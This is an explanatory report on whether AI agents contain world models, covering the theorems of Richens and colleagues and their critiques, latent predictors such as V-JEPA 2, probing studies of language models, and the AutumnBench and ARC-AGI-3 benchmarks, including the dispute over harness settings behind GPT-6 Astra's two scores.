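An agent that is competent only at depth 11 might treat an even chance as anything from about 26 to 74 per cent. At depth 101, the range narrows to 42.5 to 57.5 per cent.

The last row is more worrying because, if one restart in a hundred corrupts an order, an error of 0.015 is larger than the probability itself. An agent could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still act as though restarts never corrupted orders. The bound falls below 0.01 only when the depth exceeds 221. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents with limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions, but the rare ones may be the most expensive for a shop.

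Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. For an outcome with a 50% chance, an agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 901 has the same error bound as one with δ = 0.1 at depth 101. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on long enough goals must therefore have an accurate world model.

The theorem is compatible with part of Brooks's position. It does not require a separate component that stores predictions, so engineers may still train an agent purely by having it act and react. But the agent must still learn how the environment works, and avoiding that difficulty was a large part of the appeal of doing without a world model. The test goals also require the agent to commit itself with its first action, whereas an agent that may experiment first could learn some of the probabilities as it acts, much as Brooks suggested.

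### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem explains why narrow tools can do without a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals must all come true immediately after its first action, even perfect performance may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability.

To be perfect at such goals, an agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each desired result. Such a list might record that restarting is the best way to clear the queue at once, but not whether a restart works 99 per cent of the time or 2 per cent. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every list is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can work out the probabilities from the list.

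The shop's restart script is like a list with a single entry. Its job doesn't depend on how long the queue will stay empty, so it needs no information about that. An agent that has to keep checkout running until morning does, because it must compare an action that works for five minutes with a slower one that lasts.

### Recovering a world model in an experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

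Longer goals let an outsider recover an agent's world model more precisely, but they can't reveal what the agent hasn't learned. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst failure rate was 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that rate. The estimates were still good when the average failure rate was low, and their error shrank with depth at about the rate in the theorem. This suggests that the theorem's condition on the worst failure rate may be stronger than necessary, at least in small environments.

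Each agent in the experiment was designed to learn an explicit world model from its experience and plan with it, so the experiment does not show that agents acquire world models without being designed to. Evidence about networks without this design comes from studies of their internal workings.

### When the environment changes

The theorem varies the goal and keeps the environment fixed. Earlier, in 2024, Richens and Everitt varied the environment instead and proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal world model, which records what causes what. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition. If an agent keeps achieving a good result while parts of its world change, it must have learned how the immediate causes of that result affect it. The same reasoning applies to the causes of those causes, and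 so on for everything that influences the result.

Adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose busy database connections and payment timeouts always appear in the shop within the same minute. An agent that knows restoring the cap removes both can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. Then a software update makes requests wait indefinitely instead of timing out. An agent that knew the busy connections caused the timeouts would expect the connections to stay busy, while one that believed the timeouts caused the busy connections would expect the connections to free up.

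Transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they describe what follows from an action. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to pursue many goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem also assumes that an agent never randomizes and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

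An agent that chooses between the two alternatives by coin toss succeeds half the time, whatever the probabilities are. Since no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, the agent's failure rate is at most 0.5, even though nothing can be learned about the probabilities from its choices. The extended theorem therefore requires δ below 0.5. Its guarantee is also weaker. For a probability of 0.5 at depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that does not randomize.

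Even when states are hidden and all look identical, a nearly optimal agent must have information about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that an agent can pursue the test goals by wandering at random until it has happened to make enough trials. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. The theorem might therefore be false if the agent were penalized for slowness.

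The theorem also requires goals that refer to the real state. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the transition probabilities. For example, "Get orders into the database again" refers to the shop's real state, but "Make the error messages stop" refers only to observations, so an agent could achieve it by switching off the log.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Each either-or goal about fifty restarts, written out in full, lists 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of successes and failures. He shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. For example, suppose an optimal agent prefers betting on three successful restarts in a row to betting on one failure, but prefers betting on one failure to betting on four successes in a row. Then *P*³ ≥ 1 − *P* and *P*⁴ ≤ 1 − *P*, so *P* lies between about 0.68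 and 0.72.

### Agents that are good at some things

Published criticism has concentrated on the demand for a single failure rate across all goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent can't keep to such a rate if goals may be arbitrarily deep. Their result covers any deterministic policy that is not optimal and considers only the goal and the present state. For every δ below 1, there is some goal on which the policy does worse than δ allows. Small weaknesses can compound. For example, an agent that performs one step 90 per cent as well as possible has about half a per cent of the best success rate on a goal that repeats the step fifty times.

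This weakens the suggestion by Richens and colleagues that an agent with a high failure rate must have an arbitrarily accurate world model if its goals are deep enough, because many agents cannot keep their failure rate from rising as the depth grows. It does not refute their theorem, which applies at whatever depth the agent is still competent and also covers policies that use the history.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its choices accurately reveal that transition's probability, even if the agent is incompetent elsewhere. They tested this in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

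But certification requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance. The method can therefore check only whether an agent has learned something that its examiners already know. An uncertified transition does not prove that the agent is ignorant of it, since the agent may have predicted it correctly but planned badly.

A shop's agent might well have this kind of patchy world model. It could predict the effect of changing a connection limit but not the effect of refunding a customer twice.

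### Do the assumptions fit language-model agents?

The shop does not meet several of the assumptions. Its agent cannot return to every earlier state, because it cannot unsend an email or win back every customer who has left. The payment company updates its software, so transition probabilities change. The agent does not see the lowered cap until it asks for the list of changes. Language models usually choose among several actions at random, which Cifuentes's version allows. But the shop also wants checkout restored quickly, and his version does not cover penalties for delay.

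Competence is harder to assess because δ compares the agent with the best possible policy on each goal, and nobody knows how well that policy would do in a real shop. Knowing that an agent completes 70 per cent of a benchmark's tasks is therefore not enough to work out δ. An agent that completes most tasks but always fails a few has a δ of 1 if those few were possible.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, relax this condition. Their agent may exceed the permitted failure level on some tasks, as long as this is unlikely for a randomly drawn task. The theorem then guarantees only a partial world model, which covers the actions that reliably do what the agent intends in a given state. For example, it covers picking up a block when the robot's hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room.

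A language model also predicted the results of actions in a simulated block-moving task. With three blocks, a search that considered all actions never found a successful sequence within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first narrowed the search to actions that seemed possible, it succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. These are averages over only four runs. They suggest that a language model's predictions are more useful when a planner relies on only some of them, but they do not test the theorem, because nobody recovered a world model from an agent's choices.

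For language-model agents, then, the theorem is better taken as a reason to expect some world model than as proof of one. Even when all its assumptions hold, it shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Similarly, an astronomer could work out much about the moon's motion from a table of tides, but a sailor can follow the table without thinking about the moon. Richens and colleagues accept this limit and make no claim about what an agent knows in any deeper sense.

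The theorem also doesn't show where in the system the information is, because the policy includes the harness as well as the language model. If the harness always supplies notes with the prediction that a restart will clear the queue for only five minutes, that prediction is part of the policy even if the language model never learned it in training.

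## Where AI systems hold their world models

An agent's predictions can come from several sources. For example, an engineer may have written down what a restart does, a separate network may have learned it from recordings, or a language model may have learned it from text. The agent may also have worked it out earlier and saved it in a file. One agent can combine all of these sources.

| Where the world model sits | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
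|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by an engineer | A described state and an action | The next state, or its probability | Something the engineer left out |
| A separate learned predictor | An encoded camera image and an action | An encoding of the expected next image | Errors that build up over many steps |
| A language model's weights | Text about a situation and an action | Text, or a choice that depends on a prediction | Unfamiliar situations |
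| Notes or code made during the task | What the agent has found so far | Text for the next query, or a program's result | Information that is out of date |

### Rules written by hand

A traditional planner works from a list of actions. Each entry gives the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects that follow. For the shop, part of the list might read:

- Edit the cap. Requires permission to edit. Effect: the configuration file contains the new cap.
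- Restart the service. Requires a running server. Effect: the queue is empty, and the service uses the cap in the file.
- Place a test order. Requires a free connection. Effect: the database contains a new order.

From these entries, a program can work out that editing the cap without a restart changes nothing for customers. It will always be right if the list is. But if a builder has cut the database cable, the program will still predict a successful test order, because no entry mentions cables.

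Hand-written rules can include probabilities. Wilson and colleagues specify their maze agent's world model in two tables. One gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the other gives how reliably an observation indicates the true state. An observer can therefore trace a wrong turn to the belief behind it. But such tables quickly become too large. A shop with twenty settings and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ configurations.

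### Predictors learned from experience

Engineers can train a network on records of what followed each action instead of writing the rules. PlaNet and Dreamer, two earlier systems Zhu describes, learned to compress observations into a smaller set of numbers, predict how actions would change those numbers, and reconstruct the observations from them. An agent could then practise on predicted experience, which is cheaper than practising with a real robot.

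Reconstructing a whole image takes computation that may not help the agent act. A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts only the compressed encoding of the next image. Zhu points out that if the encoder gave the same output for every image, the predictions would be perfect but useless.

The robot version of Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) avoids this danger by keeping the encoder fixed while the predictor learns. The encoder had already learned from more than a million hours of video, and the predictor then needed under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To pick up a cup, the system plans each movement as follows.

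1. The encoder converts the current camera frame into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. It does the same with a goal image that shows the gripper holding the cup.
2. The planner draws 800 random candidate actions. Each consists of seven numbers, which change the gripper's position, orientation and opening.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the grid that it expects to follow.
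4. The planner compares each predicted grid with the goal grid by adding up the absolute differences between their numbers.
5. It draws new candidates that resemble the best ones, and repeats the comparison for ten rounds.
6. The robot carries out the resulting action, the camera takes a new frame, and the process starts again.

In symbols, the planner looks for

*a*\* = argmin ‖*P*(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *z*_goal‖₁,

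where *P* is the predictor, *s* the arm's position, *z* the encoding of the current frame and *z*_goal that of the goal image. Each action takes 16 seconds to compute. In one reaching test, the predicted distance was smallest for a movement of about 5 centimetres when the goal was 10 centimetres away. Taking a new frame after every action lets the robot make up the difference.

The researchers tested *V-JEPA 2* in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. It always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80 per cent and the box in 65 per cent. Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations without predicting outcomes, picked up and placed the cup in 15 per cent of trials and the box in 10 per cent. But *V-JEPA 2* needed two intermediate goal images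 for these tasks, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate images. Its largest predictor, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67 per cent of grasping trials, 50 per cent of lifting trials and 27 per cent of pick-and-place trials from a single goal image. Predictors with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often dropped the object. π₀.₅, a policy that follows text instructions, did better at pick-and-place (53 per cent) but never completed the lifting task. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data, a problem that would not affect a planner that works from a goal image.

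Planning success also depends on what the encoding represents. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organizes its predictions around objects and succeeded in 86.1 per cent of 108 robot-arm planning cases, compared with 35.2 per cent for a version built on V-JEPA 2.1. Part of the gain came from a better predictor, which raised success to 58.3 per cent even with the older encoding.

Perfect predictions barely reduce the remaining failures when the target is far away. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this by replacing the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors. The planner looked five steps ahead. With the simulator, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41 per cent when the target was twenty steps away. With the learned predictor, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time at twenty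 steps.

The problem was that the planner gave higher scores to actions that brought the scene closer to the target within five steps, whereas a robot may first have to move its gripper away to get a good hold. Giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised success on distant goals from 30 to 76 per cent. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range over which the planner could rank actions reliably. Size did help in *RoboJEPA*, which is consistent with this result because the planner there looked further ahead on harder tasks.

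A language model can also use a separate world model to make predictions. In *World Action Planner* (2026), an agent built on a vision-language model planned with a learned world model and placed a purple can in a basket. The data used in the world model's final training showed only a green can being placed.

### Generated environments

Some predictors serve as environments for people or agents to explore. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene from a text description and updates it as the user moves. According to Zhu and Cai, it runs at 24 frames per second and stays largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute.

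Genie 3 predicts what follows an action, but it pursues no goal. If the user stops pressing keys, nothing in the system decides where to go next. A generator becomes part of an agent only when something else uses its predictions to choose actions. *V-JEPA 2* tested this by putting Cosmos, a video generator, into the planning loop described above. With Cosmos, the planner took four minutes to choose each action and never completed the pick-and-place tasks.

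A system can also generate convincing images while keeping a poor record of the world's state. Suppose a player leaves a key on a table, explores another building for five minutes and comes back. A generator that relies on recent frames may draw an empty table. Project Eden, a research preview from VAST AI Research, is designed to keep objects in a separate structured record, but Zhu and Cai note that nobody has independently tested it. They also warn that an agent trained in a generated world may learn shortcuts that work only there.

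### Looking inside a language model

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and much of that text describes actions and their results. Some knowledge of servers helps to predict the end of "we restarted the server and the queue…". Nobody programmed this knowledge into the model as rules, so researchers have to look for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

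In an early study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then recovered the positions of the discs from its activations. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the Llama 2 language models. Both studies used probes, which are small predictors trained on activations.

An experiment in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows how a probe works. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B prompts such as "[name] was born in 19" and recorded 4,096 activations at the end of the name. A linear probe estimates the birth year *y* from this list of activations *h*:

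*ŷ* = *w* · *h* + *b*.

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the estimates accurate. If the probe is also accurate for people left out of its training data, the activations contain information about birth years.

To find out whether the language model uses that information, researchers need an intervention. They can shift the activations along the probe's direction,

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*,

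and let the language model continue. If it relies on this direction, a large enough shift should change the predicted decade from, say, the 1930s to the 1970s. Earlier work had already found a direction that steers birth years in this way, so when a probe's direction fails to steer them, the probe is at fault. *Pretty Linear Liars* finds that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to favour directions that reveal the year but do not control the answer.

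A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from it. The researcher trains the probe, which can pick up anything that correlates with the target. Similarly, anyone can work out the day of the week from the timestamps in the shop's log, but the checkout service takes payments in the same way every day. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) trained a probe on the language model Minerva-7B that distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction changed only three answers, no more than a control edit did. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that OLMo-2-1B contained decodable estimates of the hidden state of the process that generated its input. Even replacing the full set of activations at the chosen point did not steer the model's predictions, though the same method worked on other language models.

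Other interventions have succeeded. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, decoded the positions of objects described in text and found evidence that language models use those positions. A successful edit can still be misleading, because it may have changed the next word directly rather than the situation the model represents. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this by also making edits that should leave the next-word probabilities unchanged. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for world models, requiring one edit to change the whole sequence of predictions that follows.

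Most of these studies look for representations of facts or present states rather than predictions of what an action will do. *From Word to World* (2025) tested such predictions by asking language models for the next state of text-based environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, scored 57 per cent in a simulated science laboratory and 73 per cent after seeing three examples. Examples helped less in a simulated online shop, where scores levelled off in the mid-50s. Open language models trained on records of how the laboratory's state changed reached 98 per cent there.

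### The taxi-route study

The best-known evidence that an implicit world model can be incoherent comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly every next turn the networks predicted was legal, and probes suggested that the networks tracked the taxi's location.

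Vafa and colleagues argue that producing legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without tracking the board. The researchers therefore used two tests that look at longer sequences. These check whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same corner, and different continuations after routes that end at different corners.

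The networks did badly on these tests. A street map reconstructed from their routes included nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. The networks' route planning also broke down when they were forced to take detours.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion by examining the activations of one of these networks, trained on random walks. From these activations, they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They then overwrote the taxi's represented position with a corner next to its destination. For 99.3 per cent of the corners they could test, the network completed at least one route as though the taxi were there.

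They also tested individual transitions by inserting the representation of one intersection, giving the network a direction to turn, and checking which intersection became more active. It was the correct one for 76.6 per cent of streets. This is close to the strict definition of a world model, because the network predicts the next state from a state and an action.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the network had a good map, but its routes looked incoherent because it sometimes misidentified its current position. It stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakens, and another intersection's pattern can become dominant. The network then proposes a turn that is legal at that other intersection rather than the current one. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the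 interference made illegal turns much less likely.

This also changes how to interpret the test with two routes to the same corner. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, the network had represented the shared corner correctly both times. The failures came from difficult rides as a whole.

Beckmann and colleagues traced these failures in the network trained on random walks, so networks trained on shortest routes may fail for other reasons. Even with a good map, 25.6 per cent of rides with forced detours still included an illegal turn. But the diagnosis matters for improving the system, because a network that loses track of the taxi's location may need a location signal more than a new map. The evidence on Othello-GPT is also mixed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) notes that some researchers found causal links between its board representation and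 its moves, while others found the representation fragmented.

### World models built during the task

General training cannot teach a language model how a particular shop has arranged its private code, so an agent has to find out and keep a record. For a programming task, the harness may build a map of the repository, the collection of files that make up a program. The map lists the functions in each file and which other functions call them. If both checkout and refunds call the function that saves orders, the agent can predict that changing that function will affect both.

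Some records an agent makes during a task describe how to do something rather than how the world behaves. Zhu and Cai mention Voyager, an agent that explored the game Minecraft and saved working programs as reusable skills. A saved procedure for restarting a server is also a skill, whereas "after a restart, the queue refills within ten minutes" is a prediction about the world.

An agent can also write its world model as a program and run it to compare actions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested how well language models write such programs. For open-ended situations, all 27 programs from each of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed the basic checks, as did 16 or 17 from each of three other language models. A program could pass these checks and still be inaccurate. Of 134 valid programs for games, only 28 matched the reference structure exactly,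 and the most common error was adding structure that was not in the reference. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a situation can have several reasonable descriptions. For the shop, a better check would be to run the program on restarts already in the log and compare its predictions with what happened.

Even an accurate record can go out of date. Suppose the shop's agent inspected the configuration at noon and noted that the service could hold 50 database connections, but the engineer lowered the cap at two. If the agent relies on its note at six, it will predict that plenty of connections are free and look for the fault elsewhere. It could avoid this mistake by reading the setting again, which would take one tool call.

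## Tests of world understanding

Researchers can use probes to look for a world model inside a network, or they can test for one from the outside by setting a task that is hard to do without it. The easiest test to run is a fixed set of questions. An examiner could ask the shop's agent a hundred questions like "Will the queue stay empty after a restart if the cap is still 5?" and count the correct answers.

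A high score would be good news for the shop, but it would not show that the agent can learn how an unfamiliar system works, because the agent may have read about similar shops in training. The cap also appears in the question, whereas in the real incident the agent has to discover that the cap matters.

### Why fixed questions are not enough

Some designers have tried to rule out prior knowledge by making every question unlike anything online. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet released the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. In each one, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid.

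*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the ARC Prize Foundation's newest test, explains how this protection can wear off. A language model can write puzzles in the same style and attempt them, a program can check the answers, and developers can train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that style are really new to the model.

The foundation believes that something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, whether or not anyone intended it. The foundation's prompt to Gemini 3 Deep Think did not include the benchmark's name or the colour each number stands for, but the model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses. This suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it does not show how much they helped.

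New secret puzzles would solve this problem for a while, but each puzzle would still supply all the evidence needed to answer it, so the answers wouldn't show whether the system would have known what to look for. A video game requires exploration, but if it awards points from the start, a system can learn a routine that earns them without learning anything else about the game. The shop's restart script, for example, would score well in a game that gave a point for each minute the checkout worked.

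*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing with questions whose answers depend on how an environment works as a whole. An example is "Could the queue ever clear at a cap of 5?" A log of last night's events may not be enough to answer it, because it isn't about a single run of events, as "Did the queue clear last night?" is.

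An interactive test of this kind has several requirements, which the shop could meet with a copy of some other company's system:

- The agent has not seen the system before.
- It explores without a reward, and chooses its own experiments.
- It then gets a task that depends on the rules it found, preferably in an altered version of the system, so that repeating what worked earlier is not enough.
- The score depends on what the agent does. An agent that stores its knowledge as code and one that stores it as network weights can then take the same test.
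- People take the test too, which shows whether it is possible at all.

### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues call their version of this procedure WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment *M* for as long as it likes, and may reset it to its starting state at any time. When the agent declares itself ready, the examiner draws the details of a question, ξ, and converts them into a challenge:

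τ(*M*, ξ) = (*M*′, *R*, *H*),

where *M*′ is the altered environment, *R* the scoring rule and *H* the number of steps allowed. The agent knows the type of challenge before it explores, so its exploration is not entirely without direction. But it doesn't know the details, such as which rule will change.

AutumnBench applies this to 43 small grid worlds, each with three types of challenge, for 129 tasks in total. Most grids are 16 by 16 cells. Some worlds resemble Atari games or board games, while others imitate plant growth or sandcastles. In 17 of the 43 worlds, the same action in the same state can have different results. The agent can press an arrow key, click on a cell, or do nothing for a step.

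Warrier and colleagues use a treasure hunt on a 5 × 5 grid to illustrate the language in which they programmed these worlds. A newcomer sees a grey cell, a gold cell and a blue bar along the top. The newcomer might explore the grid like this.

1. The agent presses "down" and the grey cell moves down. The bar changes length too, but it could be a clock, a score or something else.
2. The agent does nothing for a few steps. The bar flickers by a cell in either direction, so it isn't a clock, and part of it is random.
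3. The agent moves the grey cell next to the gold one. The bar becomes short. It grows again as the grey cell moves away.
4. In the bottom left corner, the bar is short although no gold is nearby. The agent clicks on the neighbouring cell, which turns gold.

The agent can now infer that the grey cell is a probe and that the bar is a noisy measure of the probe's distance from the nearest treasure, hidden or visible. The three types of AutumnBench task could use these rules as follows.

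In the **masked frames** test, the agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is hidden towards the end, then chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options. For example, if the recorded actions are three presses of "down", only one option may show the probe in the right place.

**Change detection.** A rule changes while the agent is playing. For example, the bar might start getting longer near a treasure. The agent has to identify the first frame that was impossible under the old rules. A flicker of one cell would not count, because the old rules allow it.

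**Planning.** The agent gets a picture of part of the grid, for example with the probe in one corner and a hidden treasure uncovered in another. It must make that part of the grid match the picture without using the reset.

Masked-frame and planning tasks earn 1 or 0. In change detection, an answer more than one step early earns nothing, while a late answer *t* earns

1.377 / (1 − (*t*/*t*\*)e^(−*t*/*t*\*)) − 1.178,

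where *t*\* is the true time of the change. If the rule changes at step 20, an agent that answers 40 still gets 0.71, and even an extremely late answer gets about 0.2. This makes low scores on the task more telling, since an agent can collect some credit just by waiting.

### How people and language models did

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. People did better than every one of these models on all three types of task. Overall, they scored 90.2 per cent and the best of the five, o3, scored 27.5 per cent. A later run with Claude Opus 4.6 reached 39.9 per cent, which broke down like this:

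| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | What random behaviour achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Masked frames | 44.2% | 17%, by guessing among six options |
| Change detection | 19.8% | Sets off the change in 80% of attempts, but cannot identify it |
| Planning | 55.8% | 39.9%, if allowed 1,000 steps |

The planning score is less impressive than it looks because some goals are easy to reach by chance. Random play always reached the goal in nine worlds and never reached it in thirteen.

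The comparison also somewhat favours people, and the models' scores depend on the prompt, but neither effect comes close to explaining a gap of 50 points. Twenty people attempted each task, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results, chosen because some online participants make little effort. Each language model had one attempt. On a subset of eight worlds, Claude 4 Sonnet's average ranged from 6 to 26 per cent across four prompts.

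But a low score does not prove that an agent lacks a world model. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that could simulate every world using its exact rules, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three types of task. Its planner searched only ten steps ahead, and some worlds are random. So an agent can know the rules and fail to use them well, as the robot planner with a perfect simulator did when its target was far away.

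The records of the exploration phase help explain what went wrong. People reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely actions after a reset matched those before it, people averaged 0.64 and the language models between 0.19 and 0.36.

Resetting lets a player run a controlled experiment. In the treasure hunt, a player who suspects that the order of two moves matters can reset, swap those two moves and keep everything else the same. Without the reset, the second attempt would start from a different state, which could explain any difference in the result.

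People also changed what they tried to suit the world they were in. In one board game, they clicked on about 76 different cells on average, while the language models clicked on between 7 and 23. In another game, people clicked on a single cell, while the models clicked on between 2 and 11.

Warrier and colleagues found that no-ops and resets each made up 12.5 per cent of people's actions, but together made up less than 7 per cent of every language model's. I would give the no-ops less weight than the resets.

 

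The version of the test for people ran in real time and recorded a "do nothing" action whenever somebody paused, while the language models had to choose that action. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that resets cause better learning. To find out, someone would have to make language models reset more often and see whether their scores rose.

Some failures came after exploration. In masked-frame tasks, language models sometimes recognized that the recording contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still applied the rule in their answers.

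### ARC-AGI-3

Claude Opus 4.6, the best language model on AutumnBench, scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out in March 2026, according to the paper's April revision. This was the highest score of any system at release.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, of which the foundation has published 25. Each game is a series of levels on a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that describe unknown environments by writing programs, counts 183 levels in the public games. The player can use up to five keys, an undo action and clicks. The instructions to a language model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and do not explain what winning involves.

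The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that knowing that green means "go" would be no help. They also checked that luck would not be enough, by requiring that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. (The first level of each game is an exception, since it serves as a tutorial.)

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that every game met this threshold, not that a typical person solves them all.

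The score depends on the number of actions. If *h* is roughly the median number among people who finished a level, and *a* is the number the system took, the system's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating people. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so a system that completes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. At half that pace, it scores 10 per cent.

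The score counts only actions in the game, with no limit on how long a system can think between them. It therefore measures how much experience a system needs, which is reasonable if experience is expensive, as when customers pay for each experiment.

Claude Opus 5 raised the best score on the semi-private games from 0.50 per cent to 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 62.7 per cent in September. All three scores are from the foundation's own minimal harness, now called the Standard harness.

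### One language model, two scores

On the day it published the 62.7 per cent score, the foundation also published a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. The scores differed because the two tests used different harnesses.

The dispute behind this began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness handled the history of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames, while some levels take people around 50 actions.

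OpenAI reran the public games after changing the harness to keep the model's private reasoning and to replace old messages with a summary instead of deleting them (compaction). The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3 per cent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2, but Sol's score is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the harder semi-private ones. The article also reports that Chollet, in reply, rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

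ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
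| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On one reading, the 99.9 per cent belongs to an assembled system, and the language model's own understanding is closer to the lower figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning outside it. On this view, a system that really understood a game could write down what it needed for the next move. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Those conditions are also the same for every company's models.

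OpenAI's alternative interpretation is that the Standard harness measures forgetting. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that they couldn't understand the game. The adapter does not contain the rules of any game, so the system worked out whatever it knew about a game by playing.

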